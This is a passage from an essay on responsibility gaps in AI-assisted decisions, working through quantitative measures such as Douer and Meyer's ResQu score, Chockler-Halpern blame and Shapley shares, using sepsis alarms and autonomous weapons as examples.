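
Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, counts Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among them. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice with several parts, such as demanding reasons, criticising character and imposing sanctions, and that it can adapt to new technology. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges people who worry about gaps to specify more precisely when one occurs and to explain why it would be bad.

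Khomkhunsorn adds two arguments from the same debate. The first is that Matthias requires too much control for blame, when partial or indirect control can be enough. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame because they chose to drink and drive and could foresee the risk. The second is that some harm is blameless. If a pedestrian runs in front of a careful driver who has no time to stop, the driver is not to blame for the death. Most people would call this a tragedy and would not think that someone ought to be blamed for it.

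Suppose the hospital has tested the sepsis alarm, staffed the ward properly and trained the nurses. The alarm misses a patient with sepsis, who dies. Nobody could have predicted that it would miss this patient, but the hospital and the maker both knew it would miss about one case in ten, and they chose to use it. If that choice was reasonable, perhaps because the alternative was no screening at all, the death resembles the careful driver's accident. If it was unreasonable, whoever made it is to blame. The sceptics seem to be right about this case, because people can be responsible for accepting a predictable error rate even when they could not have predicted the particular error.

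Matthias has a better case if the alarm keeps learning. Suppose it retrains itself every month on the hospital's own records. Nurses often silence alarms about very old patients, whose readings are unusual even when they are well, and the software gradually stops flagging those patients. Nobody chose this or knew about it, but the hospital could have tested each new version before switching it on, or compared the ages of the patients whose sepsis it missed. The hospital was negligent if it did neither, but if it did both and the tests failed to reveal the fault, probably nobody was to blame. That leaves a responsibility gap only on the view that someone must always be to blame for a death like this.

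Danaher, as Khomkhunsorn explains, uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. For operators this is the most worrying version of the problem, because a family looking for someone to blame will find the nurse much more easily than the people who approved the update.

Khomkhunsorn rejects the gap in blame but believes there is a gap in explanation, because people who work with AI may stop seeing its results as their own, so that nobody feels obliged to explain them. Even if the nurse followed the protocol, the manager bought an approved product, and the maker handed over the settings, the family may still have no explanation. A hospital can address this in advance by naming someone who must know the alarm's miss rate and explain it, much as Rite Aid had to name someone to run its monitoring.

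### Paying victims without finding blame

When a relative dies, a family may lose an income even if nobody was at fault. Matthias himself notes that society already spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance, so victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

Legislators could make the deploying organisation strictly liable for harm its alarm causes, as many jurisdictions already do with companies that use explosives. The family would not have to prove that the staffing was unreasonable. The hospital would also have a reason to reduce errors that no court would call negligent, and to consider whether the alarm is worth using.

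Strict liability works better for false alarms than for misses. If a nurse gives a patient harmful fluids because of a false alarm, or a shop assistant searches an innocent customer, the harm would not have happened without the system. But in the screening programme with 100 real cases, a hospital that uses the alarm catches 90 and would have to pay for the other ten, while a hospital with no alarm might catch far fewer and pay nothing. Strict liability for misses could therefore lead hospitals to give up a programme that saves lives, unless it applied only when staff had dropped checks because of the alarm.

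A no-fault scheme pays victims from a common fund. New Zealand has had one for accidental injuries since 1974, financed by levies and taxes. In exchange, injured people can't sue for compensatory damages. For medical injuries, the scheme can cover faulty equipment and delays in treatment, but not harm that comes wholly or substantially from the patient's existing illness. The family of a sepsis patient would not need to show that anyone was careless, but they would still need evidence that earlier treatment would have made a difference, as they would in court.

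Such a scheme also leaves some victims out. The boys police handcuffed at Kenwood would probably get little for their fear and humiliation, because New Zealand's fund generally pays for psychological harm only when it results from a physical injury, a sexual crime or an event at work.

A payment also doesn't explain what went wrong. New Zealand has a separate Health and Disability Commissioner to investigate patients' complaints. A country that set up a fund without such an office might pay year after year for injuries caused by the same faulty alarm. The hospital would also have less reason to fix the alarm if its levy stayed the same however many patients it harmed. Charging more to hospitals with worse records would help, but somebody would have to decide how many of the injuries the hospital caused and how many the alarm's maker caused. The same problem arises when a hospital that has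 paid a family in full tries to recover some of the money from the maker.

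## The view that responsibility should follow measured contribution

A jury that divides damages by percentage doesn't have to explain its figures, so nobody can check why Tesla's share of responsibility for the Key Largo crash was 33% rather than 20% or 50%. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to calculate something close to the operator's share. Their ResQu model, first circulated in 2018 and published in its final form in 2020, measures how far the operator, rather than the classifier, determines the action taken.

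The moral argument for such a score is about fairness. It seems wrong to hold an operator responsible for a result if a classifier in effect makes the decision and the operator only passes it on, and much less wrong if the operator had independent information and used it. Job titles and written procedures often don't show which case applies. Douer and Meyer cite Elish's moral crumple zone as an example of what can happen when designers keep a person in a system to handle failures that the person can't handle.

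Counting only what the operator adds also fits an everyday intuition about credit. Gerstenberg, a Stanford psychologist who studies how people assign responsibility, gives the example of Nine Ball, the hacker in the heist film *Ocean's 8*. The gang would have struggled to find anyone else with her skills, so she is arguably more responsible for its success than someone easier to replace. By the same reasoning, an operator who always follows the classifier's recommendation contributes little, because a wire from the classifier to the switch would produce the same actions.

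### Four stages of a decision

The model borrows four stages from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. On a hospital ward with a sepsis alarm they look like this:

1. Acquiring information: the sensors record heart rate and temperature, and the nurse looks at the patient.
2. Analysing it: the program calculates a score, and the nurse forms a view of how likely sepsis is.
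3. Selecting an action: the alarm sounds or stays silent, and the nurse decides whether to call a doctor.
4. Implementing the action: somebody starts the antibiotics, or nobody does.

A designer can leave any stage to the person, automate it fully or choose something in between. Information can also pass between the person and the alarm, as when a nurse considers the alarm's output among other things.

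Douer and Meyer write Y for the machine's part at each stage, X for the person's part and Z for the action that finally happens. In the general model, the operator's responsibility is the share of the uncertainty about Z that remains once somebody knows everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. Alarms allow a shorter version. The nurse has the last word, so the final action is simply the nurse's choice, X. All that the nurse learns from the machine is whether it classified the case as a signal, Y. The score is then:

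responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948.

### Entropy, and a worked example

Suppose someone has to guess in each case whether an operator will act. If the operator acts half the time, guessing is like calling a fair coin toss, and the uncertainty is one bit per case. If the operator acts in one case in 100, the guesser can always answer "no" and rarely be wrong, so the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits per case.

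The formula behind these figures is:

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible action, and Σ means adding up over all of them. The quantity −log₂ p measures how surprising an action is. It is 0 for an action that is certain, 1 for one with a probability of one half and 2 for one with a probability of one quarter. Entropy is the average surprise.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about the operator's action once the classifier's report is known. It is the average of the action's entropy in flagged cases and its entropy in unflagged cases, weighted by how common each kind of case is.

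Take 1,000 cases, of which the classifier flags 200. The operator acts on 180 of those and on 40 of the other 800.

| | Operator acts | Operator does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the case | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The operator acts in 22% of cases. Acting carries a surprise of 2.18 bits and not acting a surprise of 0.36 bits, so:

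H(X) = (0.22 × 2.18) + (0.78 × 0.36) = 0.76 bits

In flagged cases the operator acts 90% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. In unflagged cases the figure is 5%, which gives 0.29 bits. One case in five is flagged, so:

H(X|Y) = (0.2 × 0.47) + (0.8 × 0.29) = 0.32 bits

Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives a score of about 42%.

The 2020 paper also writes the score in an equivalent form, (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X). H(X,Y) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about both answers together. It comes from the four inner cells of the table and is 1.04 bits here. H(Y), the uncertainty about the classifier's output alone, is 0.72 bits, so the difference is again 0.32 bits. At least two related papers, including *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019), misprint the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which would give 37% in this example.

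The operator departed from the classifier in only 60 of the 1,000 cases, or 6%. The 42% score is much higher because it is a share of the uncertainty, and there was little uncertainty to begin with, since always guessing "no" would have been right 78% of the time. So the score doesn't mean that the operator decided 42% of the cases, let alone caused 42% of any injuries.

The table also omits how many of the 1,000 cases were real, which most people would want to know before holding anybody responsible. The score is 42% whether the 20 flags that the operator dismissed were all false alarms or all patients with sepsis.

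### What gives 0 and what gives 1

The score is 0 when the classifier's output completely determines what the operator does. If an operator acts on all 200 flagged cases and no others, anyone who can see the flags can predict every action with certainty. Douer and colleagues found a real job like this in the control room of an Israeli dairy, where one alert was so reliable that the operator's best policy was always to act on it.

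The score is 1 when the flags don't help predict whether the operator will act. This happens if the operator acts on the same proportion of flagged and unflagged cases, for example 22% of each.

| How the operator behaves | Acts on flagged cases (of 200) | Acts on other cases (of 800) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every flag | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the reverse of what the classifier recommends | 0 | 800 | 0 |
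| Follows every flag except two | 198 | 0 | 2% |
| The worked example | 180 | 40 | 42% |
| Acts on 22% of cases, whatever the flag | 44 | 176 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 100 | 400 | 100% |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | No score |

Some of these results are odd. An operator who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because the flags still predict each action perfectly. An operator who never acts has no score, because H(X) is zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. This is awkward for alarms, since an investigator may want to assess exactly the operator who has stopped responding.

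### A weapon that needs a person's approval

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified autonomous weapon, one that finds and classifies possible targets by itself but leaves a person able to approve or stop each attack. Their weapon detects everything in its area. The difficulty is in telling targets from "noise", meaning things that resemble targets but that nobody should attack. The analysis uses signal detection theory, so both the operator and the classifier have a sensitivity, d′, and a threshold, β. It makes five main assumptions:

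- The readings for targets and for noise form two bell curves of equal width.
- The designers and the operator attach the same costs and benefits to each outcome, and both try to get the best result on average.
- The operator's values don't change with what the classifier reports.
- Operator and classifier use separate information. One might go by how an object looks and the other by its electromagnetic signals.
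- The operator is rational and knows how sensitive the classifier is and where its threshold lies, though not whether it is right in a particular case.

A rational operator revises the odds, and so the threshold (β), after each report from the classifier. In the paper's main example, one object in five is a target, and the costs are such that someone working alone should use a β of 2.7. Suppose the classifier has a d′ of 2. When it reports a target, the probability that the object is one rises from 20% to about 72%, and the operator's β should drop to about 0.26. When it reports noise, the probability falls to about 8%, and β should rise to about 8. An operator with a d′ of 1 who does this will approve 92% of the attacks the classifier recommends and order attacks on fewer than 1% of the objects it reports as noise. The resulting score is just under 20%.

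The score generally falls as the classifier gets better and rises as the operator gets better. It depends mostly on the ratio between their sensitivities (d′). The score is below 20% if the classifier's d′ is more than twice the operator's, and close to 0% if it is more than three times the operator's. It is close to 100% if the classifier's d′ is less than a third of the operator's. When the two are equally sensitive, the score depends on how sensitive they are. It is 40% to 60% if both are good, because the operator has reason to weigh their own information and the classifier's about equally. It is 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor classifier adds little useful information even for a poor operator.

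The score can rise when the operator and the classifier use different thresholds. Suppose the weapon's designers set its classifier to report anything that might be a target, while the operator thinks that killing a civilian is far worse than letting a target escape. The reports are then less useful for the operator's decision, so a rational operator will give them less weight. With a classifier three times as sensitive as the operator, the score is under 10% when the thresholds are similar, but between 40% and 50% when one β is more than ten times the other. The mismatch has a larger effect when the classifier is only one and a half times as sensitive, and almost none when the operator is the better detector.

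On a ward, too, nurses' measured responsibility can rise because of a decision somebody else made. If a hospital installs an alarm with a badly chosen threshold, its nurses have to sort out more of the cases themselves, which can push their scores up.

Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They quote a 2012 American policy requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Their hypothetical weapon would comply because a person can veto every attack. Yet if its classifier were good enough, that person would determine almost nothing. In a later paper, they repeat an example from the debate about such weapons, in which an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise an attack whenever a light goes on.

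They also found that the score is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack (in the loop) or only has the chance to stop it (on the loop), because the same information passes between person and machine in both arrangements. But the model leaves out time, which is a large part of why people care about the distinction. An operator on the loop who is slow or has been called away lets the attack happen.

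### The case for using the score

The score's most straightforward use is in design. An engineer can estimate it before anyone builds the system, from the expected sensitivities, thresholds and base rate. If it is near zero, the operator's role is mostly nominal, and the company can still give the operator an independent source of information, add duties that people perform better than the machine, or automate the job openly. Douer and Meyer warn that operators who contribute very little may lose motivation or interfere too much, and that either would make the whole system perform worse.

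Regulators could use the measure to test whether a person's involvement is real. Douer and Meyer discuss Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An institution can appear to comply by adding an employee who approves what the software recommends, but that employee's score would probably be minimal. Douer and Meyer think lawmakers face a choice between letting machines work alone and limiting what machines do. They fear that improving the machines while keeping a person involved may create jobs that exist only to satisfy a rule.

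The third use Douer and Meyer propose for the score is to protect operators. Somebody who contributed almost nothing may face legal liability, or blame themselves, because the procedures named them as the decision-maker. Douer and Meyer hope the score could expose such cases and "perhaps" change how the law treats them. They also suggest showing it to operators and managers as routine feedback, to give both a more realistic idea of what the operator adds.

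The design use is the most convincing of these, because a designer can compare two versions of a system without treating either figure as exact. Douer and Meyer similarly note that a rough idea of how the two sensitivities compare is often enough to place the score within a narrow range. A regulator who set a minimum score would run into a different problem, because the easiest way to raise an operator's score is to supply a worse classifier. Douer and Meyer accept that giving people a larger role may mean giving up some performance. On a sepsis ward, that loss could lead to deaths.

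### The coin-tosser

An operator who ignores both the patient and the alarm and decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score, 1. Nobody would call this meaningful human control, so the measure seems flawed.

Douer and Meyer can reply that their weapon analysis assumes a rational operator, who does not toss coins. They also state that their model has no "internal noise", meaning that nothing random comes between the information and the action. Any uncertainty that the classifier leaves must then come from something the operator saw or valued. Under these assumptions, a high score does reflect a person using their own information and judgement.

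These replies work better for the theoretical scores than for the measured ones. Douer and Meyer write that the general model needs no particular assumption about rationality, and in their laboratory they calculated scores from what people actually did. Participants who were much worse than the classifier scored 46% on average, whereas a rational person in their place would have scored 12%. They had trusted themselves too much, and their interference made the results worse than the classifier's own. Someone who saw only the 46% might have thought it showed a healthy level of human involvement.

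A better reply is that the coin-tosser did determine what happened. The alarm had no influence, so if a patient died because the coin came up tails, it would be absurd to say that the alarm shared the decision. A score of 1 is correct as a claim about causes, and most people would also say that the coin-tosser deserves the blame.

The objection mainly affects the claim that the score measures "meaningful" involvement. Douer and Meyer base that claim on the premise that a person needs some causal responsibility to have meaningful control, but the premise doesn't imply that causal responsibility is enough. A score near 0 is therefore some evidence that an operator lacks meaningful control, while a score near 1 is not evidence that the operator has it. An auditor would also need to know how often the operator was right when they went against the classifier.

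### The redundant checker

The opposite case is harder to answer. A nurse may examine every patient carefully, whether or not the alarm has sounded, and always reach the same conclusion as the alarm because it is extremely accurate. This nurse scores 0, and so does a colleague who never leaves the desk and approves whatever the alarm recommends.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, explain that a score of 0 means the same outcomes would have occurred without the human. That is true of both nurses. But the careful nurse was still useful, because they would have caught a mistake if there had been one, and the hospital was paying for that.

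In the measure's defense, the theoretical score averages over everything that might happen, not only what did. If the alarm makes occasional mistakes that the nurse would catch, the true score is above 0 even if no mistake has yet occurred. But it may not be far above 0. Suppose that two of the 200 flags are false, and that the nurse spots both and accepts the other 198. The nurse's score is then about 2%, as the table of operators' scores shows. It is this low even though the nurse prevented every wrong treatment the alarm would have caused, because entropy depends on how often something happens, not on how much harm it does.

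Agreement causes another difficulty for operators who are better than the classifier. Douer and Meyer offer a proof that the score approaches 1 as the operator's sensitivity outgrows the classifier's. The proof treats an operator who ignores the classifier as statistically independent of it, but two competent detectors will often agree without communicating because they are looking at the same patients. With the intensive-care sepsis alarm (90% hit rate, 5% false-alarm rate, 20% base rate), a doctor who diagnosed every patient correctly without ever looking at the alarm would score only about 39%, despite having made every decision alone. The score attributes the other 61% or so to the alarm only because somebody could have used the alarm to predict the doctor's decisions.

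The result does hold if the ratio changes because the classifier becomes useless. The error is also small in the plotted range, because a classifier with a third of the operator's sensitivity is weak there. But the error grows with better classifiers, which are the reason for having the model.

The score therefore measures the operator's unique contribution and excludes anything the person and the machine could each have done alone. That is reasonable for a designer who wants to know whether the operator adds anything. But it is a poor way to divide responsibility, because people don't usually excuse someone's mistake on the grounds that another person would have made it independently.

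### Tired operators and changing conditions

Entropy is an average, so the model requires conditions that stay the same long enough for that average to be meaningful. The process must be "stationary", which means that its probabilities don't change over time, and "ergodic", which means that a long enough record reveals them. Real workplaces often don't meet these requirements, because operators learn and get tired, and makers update their software. Douer and Meyer advise restricting the calculation to stable periods or, where that is impossible, treating the result with caution and testing how much it changes under different assumptions.

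Fatigue can change the score a lot. If the weapon's operator and classifier both have a d′ of 2, the operator's score is about 55%. If fatigue lowers the operator's d′ to 1, and they sensibly rely more on the classifier, the score drops to about 20%. An average for the whole shift would be too low for the first hour and too high for the last.

Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, offer a separate model for conditions that change over time, based instead on the strength of a cause. They find that automation has a major influence only with certain combinations of human and classifier sensitivity, because even an excellent classifier is unlikely to sway a person who is also an excellent detector. In their model, responsibility shifts so sharply when fatigue or something else changes the operator's abilities that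 they describe a "Responsibility Cliff".

Measured contribution depends on how well an operator could tell real problems from false alarms, but not on who was at fault if they did it badly. A lower score seems fair for a nurse exhausted by fifty false alarms, because the hospital arranged the shift and the nurse has less to add. But an operator who turned up drunk might lose just as much sensitivity, and their score would fall by the same amount even though they were more to blame.

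### From contribution to blame

Douer and Meyer describe the score as a measure of causal responsibility and do not claim that it measures blame. They also write that they "do not prescribe, recommend or criticize" ways of involving people in a process. This defends them well against several of these objections, including the one about the drunk operator, but it is harder to reconcile with their warning about "falsely" claiming that an operator is responsible for harm. If the score measures only causal share, a low score can't show that calling somebody liable is false, because liability may depend on a duty the person neglected.

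Anyone who wants responsibility to follow the score therefore needs a further premise, that people should answer for harm in proportion to what they uniquely contributed. The doctrine of comparative fault supports this premise only in part. Douer and Meyer describe it as dividing damages in proportion to each party's contribution, but juries generally also weigh how badly each party behaved. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise a different group of measures, based on who made a difference to an outcome, because they tend to blame whoever contributes more. They think attribution should take account of what each party ought to have known. The same criticism applies to ResQu, because a skilled operator who does most of the work alongside a poor classifier will have a high score even when everything goes well.

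The score also doesn't divide responsibility among all the parties to a lawsuit. If an operator scores 42%, the other 58% belongs to the classifier, which can't pay damages. Some of that 58% reflects the maker's choice of sensors and training data, and some may reflect a threshold that the hospital changed. The formula doesn't separate the two, so a hospital that has paid a family can't use it to claim money back from the maker.

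ResQu also gives an average over many decisions, whereas courts usually have to decide about a single event, such as one patient's care on one night. The score relies on entropy, which needs probabilities, and a single event provides only one alarm and one response. Douer and Meyer accepted this limitation from the start, and their 2023 paper proposes separate measures for single events.

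## Scoring a single past decision, and rival measures

In 2011 one trader's unauthorised deals cost the Swiss bank UBS more than $2 billion. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems. The chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer begin their 2023 paper with this case and ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning and something goes wrong. They can't judge the response to a single warning from the average ResQu score, so they propose two other measures. One is the operator's share of the information behind the decision. The other, "reasonability", compares what the operator did with the best choice available on that information.

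Douer and Meyer don't calculate either figure for UBS. Anyone calculating them would need to know how often the bank's system raised true and false alarms, how well its employees could detect fraud without the system, and what they stood to gain or lose. The results would also apply only to people who received the warning, so no one could use them to condemn or excuse the chief executive unless the warning had reached that level.

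Both measures cover decisions that a person made. If a machine acts by itself, as when a car brakes automatically, Douer and Meyer put the person's contribution at zero. A score of zero is fair for a driver who had no time to react, but less fair for a moderator who sees that a filter has deleted the wrong post and doesn't restore it.

### The operator's share of the information

In Douer and Meyer's worked example, one case in five is a signal. The classifier has a d′ of 2, catches 69% of signals and sounds for 7% of noise. The operator has a d′ of 1.5 and sees a different property of each case than the classifier does. In one case, the alarm sounds, but the operator's own reading points strongly to noise, at 1.5 standard deviations below the average for noise and 3 below the average for signals. The operator rejects the alarm, and the case turns out to be a signal.

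The share depends on three estimates of the probability that the case was a signal:

- 72%, using the base rate and the alarm
- 1%, using the base rate and the operator's reading
- 8%, using everything

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The base rate gives odds of a signal of 1 to 4. An alarm is about ten times as likely for a signal as for noise, so it raises the odds to just over 2.5 to 1, a probability of 72%. The operator's reading is about 29 times as likely for noise as for a signal, so it lowers the odds to about 1 to 11.5, or 8%.

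Douer and Meyer then measure how far the combined estimate is from each of the others:

operator's share = D(combined, alarm only) / [D(combined, alarm only) + D(combined, operator only)]

D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For two sets P and Q, with M as the average of the two:

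D(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

The distance between 8% and 72% is 0.58, and the distance between 8% and 1% is 0.16. Dividing 0.58 by their sum gives the operator a share of about 79%. Although the operator was the weaker detector, they supplied most of the information because this reading was so clear. If the reading had fitted signal and noise equally well, the combined estimate would have been the same as the alarm's, and the operator's share would have been zero.

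This measure handles agreement better than the average score does. It gives 50% to an operator whose own evidence points the same way as the alarm's and is equally strong, whereas a careful nurse who always agrees with an accurate alarm has an average score of 0. The ratio can still mislead when both distances are tiny, since an operator might have a low share even though their own observation would have been almost enough. Douer and Meyer therefore recommend reporting the distances as well.

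The 79% describes an ideal operator, who knows the classifier's error rates and combines the evidence perfectly. It would be the same whether the real operator had weighed the alarm carefully, obeyed it or never noticed it. A civil court would usually ask whether the probability that the operator caused the loss exceeds 50%, and the 79% is not that probability.

### Whether rejecting the alarm was reasonable

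To judge the action itself, Douer and Meyer attach a payoff to each outcome. A correct decision earns 10 points, accepting noise costs 10 and missing a signal costs 20. (One line of the paper gives the payoff for a miss as 20, without the minus sign, but the calculations use −20.) With an 8% chance of a signal, the expected values are:

accept: (0.08 × 10) + (0.92 × −10) = −8.4

reject: (0.08 × −20) + (0.92 × 10) = 7.6

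Rejecting is better by 16 points. Douer and Meyer don't want to condemn an operator for choosing an option that was only slightly worse, so they convert the expected values into probabilities with the softmax function, a common model of choice in which people usually but not always pick the better option. They divide the probability of the action taken by the probability of the best action, which simplifies to:

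reasonability = e^(expected value of the action − expected value of the best action)

Rejecting the alarm therefore scores 1. Accepting it would have scored e^−16, about one nine-millionth. The operator's decision was entirely reasonable, although a rational person in that position would be wrong 8% of the time.

The measure's main strength is that it leaves out hindsight, which resembles what courts do. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Here, accepting the alarm would have meant an expected loss of 18.4 points (a 92% chance of losing 20 by responding to noise) and an expected gain of only 2.4.

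#### Changing the units

The score depends on the unit used for the payoffs. If the payoffs in the example are expressed in hundreds of dollars instead of dollars, the gap of 16 becomes 0.16, and accepting the alarm scores e^−0.16, or about 0.85, instead of almost 0. On that scale no decision could score below 0.74, even if the operator dismissed something that was certainly a signal.

The best action scores 1 in any unit, so the choice of unit can't make the operator's rejection look unreasonable. It affects only how lenient the score is towards second-best decisions, which are the only ones that need a score. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their results are almost always close to 0 or 1 and attribute this to the exponential function, but the size of the payoffs matters just as much. In their units, accepting becomes the better choice once the probability of a signal passes 40%, and the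 worse action scores above 0.1 only if that probability is between about 35% and 45%. Smaller payoffs would widen this range.

Adding a scale factor would solve the problem. Softmax models often include one estimated from people's actual choices, and an investigator could estimate it from how competent operators respond to similar cases. The score would then measure how much less often competent colleagues choose the action in question, which is close to the test in negligence law.

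The relative size of the payoffs is harder to settle. If the penalty for a miss were more than 220 points instead of 20, accepting the alarm would have been the better choice even at 8%. A patient's lawyer could plausibly argue for a ratio like that on a sepsis ward, where a miss can kill and a needless call to a doctor may waste only a few minutes. The parties would then dispute the formula's inputs instead of the nurse's conduct, which may at least make the disagreement clearer.

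They would also have to agree on whose payoffs to use. Douer and Meyer define them as the values the operator attaches to each outcome. They also note that bank employees may hesitate to act on a fraud alert because they could lose a supervisor's trust if they are wrong. Ignoring a probable fraud could then score as reasonable for an employee with that fear. A court would presumably care more about what the fraud would cost its victims.

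### Other scores for the same dismissed alarm

Suppose the operator in the example is a nurse and the signal is sepsis. The alarm sounds, the patient looks unusually well, and the nurse silences the alarm. The patient dies, but prompt treatment would have saved them.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility based on what would have happened if things had been different. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made the difference. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

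The nurse's responsibility is 1, because calling a doctor would have saved the patient. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility the person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. They illustrate it with ten marksmen who shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none knows who. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same calculation gives the nurse a degree of blame of 0.08.

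A court might prefer to ask what the nurse should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 given what the doctor knew, but high if a competent doctor would have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Likewise, if a competent nurse would have ordered a blood test that would have shown a 90% chance of sepsis, the nurse's blame rises from 0.08 to 0.9.

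Blame and reasonability both use the 8% estimate, but blame leaves out the downsides of responding. Blame would be 0.08 whether the treatment was harmless or likely to injure a healthy patient. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions omit intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements need.

Their scores also depend on how the event is modeled. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Suzy's responsibility for the broken bottle is either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows that Billy's accurate throw might have missed. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, because normality affects what people call a cause. On a ward where everybody silences alarms about patients who look well, people might see the staffing, rather than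 the nurse, as the cause.

#### When two people decide

The measures differ more sharply when a nurse and a doctor share the decision. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count a person as responsible only if they had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. In one of their examples, a prisoner will avoid execution only if a clemency board and a state governor both support clemency. If neither does and the prisoner proves to be innocent, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. The opposite problem is diffusion, in which several people are each responsible and can blame one another.

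*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result. Each party's share is the average amount it adds to the probability of harm, taken over every order in which the parties could join. The calculation assumes that parties who have not yet joined do their best to prevent the harm.

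If the nurse and the doctor both decline to treat the patient, the results are as follows.

| Who can start treatment | Degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1) | Could anyone have guaranteed prevention? | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse alone (no doctor involved) | Nurse 1 | The nurse | Nurse 1 |
| Only the two together | ½ each | Nobody (a gap) | ½ each |
| Either of them | 1 each | Both (diffusion) | ½ each |

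Only the Shapley shares add up to 1 in every row, which makes them the easiest to turn into percentages of damages. The measures disagree in the middle row because they define responsibility differently. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) distinguishes active from passive responsibility. A person has active responsibility if their action ensures the harm whatever others do, and passive responsibility if they could have prevented it with everyone else's actions unchanged. If treatment needs both people, each has only active responsibility. If either can start it alone, each has only passive responsibility. Mu and Oren also tested three ways of quantifying such concepts in a simple game, and the three gave different results.

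Under Jiang and Naumov's definition, a rule about who must approve a decision can leave the person who carries it out not responsible for the result. At the hospital where Melissa Beebe worked, a nurse needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. A nurse there who gives harmful fluids without objecting is not responsible by this definition, because an objection would not have guaranteed a different result, but many people would still expect the nurse to object.

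Changing the order of decisions sometimes closes a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that avoids disqualification if its only woman wears the same colour as at least one of its two men. If all three choose independently and she matches neither man, nobody is responsible. If she chooses last, knowing the men's choices, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. This gives the final-decision view some formal support, but only when the last person to decide can still prevent the harm. In the clemency case, no order closes the gap, because whoever decides first can make the other's decision irrelevant.

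Responsibility in this sense also differs from fault. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. Although he was trying to obey the law, the uncle counts as responsible because he could have prevented the collision by driving on, whereas the lorry driver could not have stopped in time.

#### When treatment might have failed

Sepsis treatment does not always work. If prompt antibiotics would have saved only 80% of patients like this one, the nurse could not have guaranteed survival, so nobody would be responsible under a strict reading of Jiang and Naumov's definition. Mu and Najib's measure handles chance better and would give the nurse a score of 0.8.

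They demonstrate it with two self-driving vehicles that approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. Both would have failed 12% of the time, so nobody is responsible for that part of the risk. The remaining 0.88 is split into 0.64 for the first vehicle and 0.24 for the second. The vehicle with better brakes gets more because it gave up a better chance of preventing the crash.

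That seems fair when both parties ignored a danger. It is less fair to a skilled nurse who makes an honest mistake, because the calculation includes what the nurse could have done but not whether there was good reason to do it.

### The decision to install the alarm

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin propose a measure of blame that applies to the people who chose the system. They compare the probability of a bad outcome under the chosen arrangement with its probability under another, such as having people decide every case. If nurses who examine every patient miss 5% of sepsis cases, but miss 8% when they examine only patients who set off an alarm, the arrangement's blameworthiness is 0.03. If the alarm reduces misses, the blameworthiness is 0.

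They then multiply the result by a discount factor between 0 and 1, which reflects how much time or money the arrangement saves. One argument for the discount is that a hospital may be able to use the hours it saves to help other patients. But somebody has to decide how much a saving can excuse, and a hospital that saves more money could receive less blame for the same number of extra deaths.

For a specific mistake, Qi and colleagues ask whether a person working alone would also have made it. They call the outcome "inevitable" if so and "avoidable" if not.

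| | System asked for human help | System did not ask |
|---|---|---|
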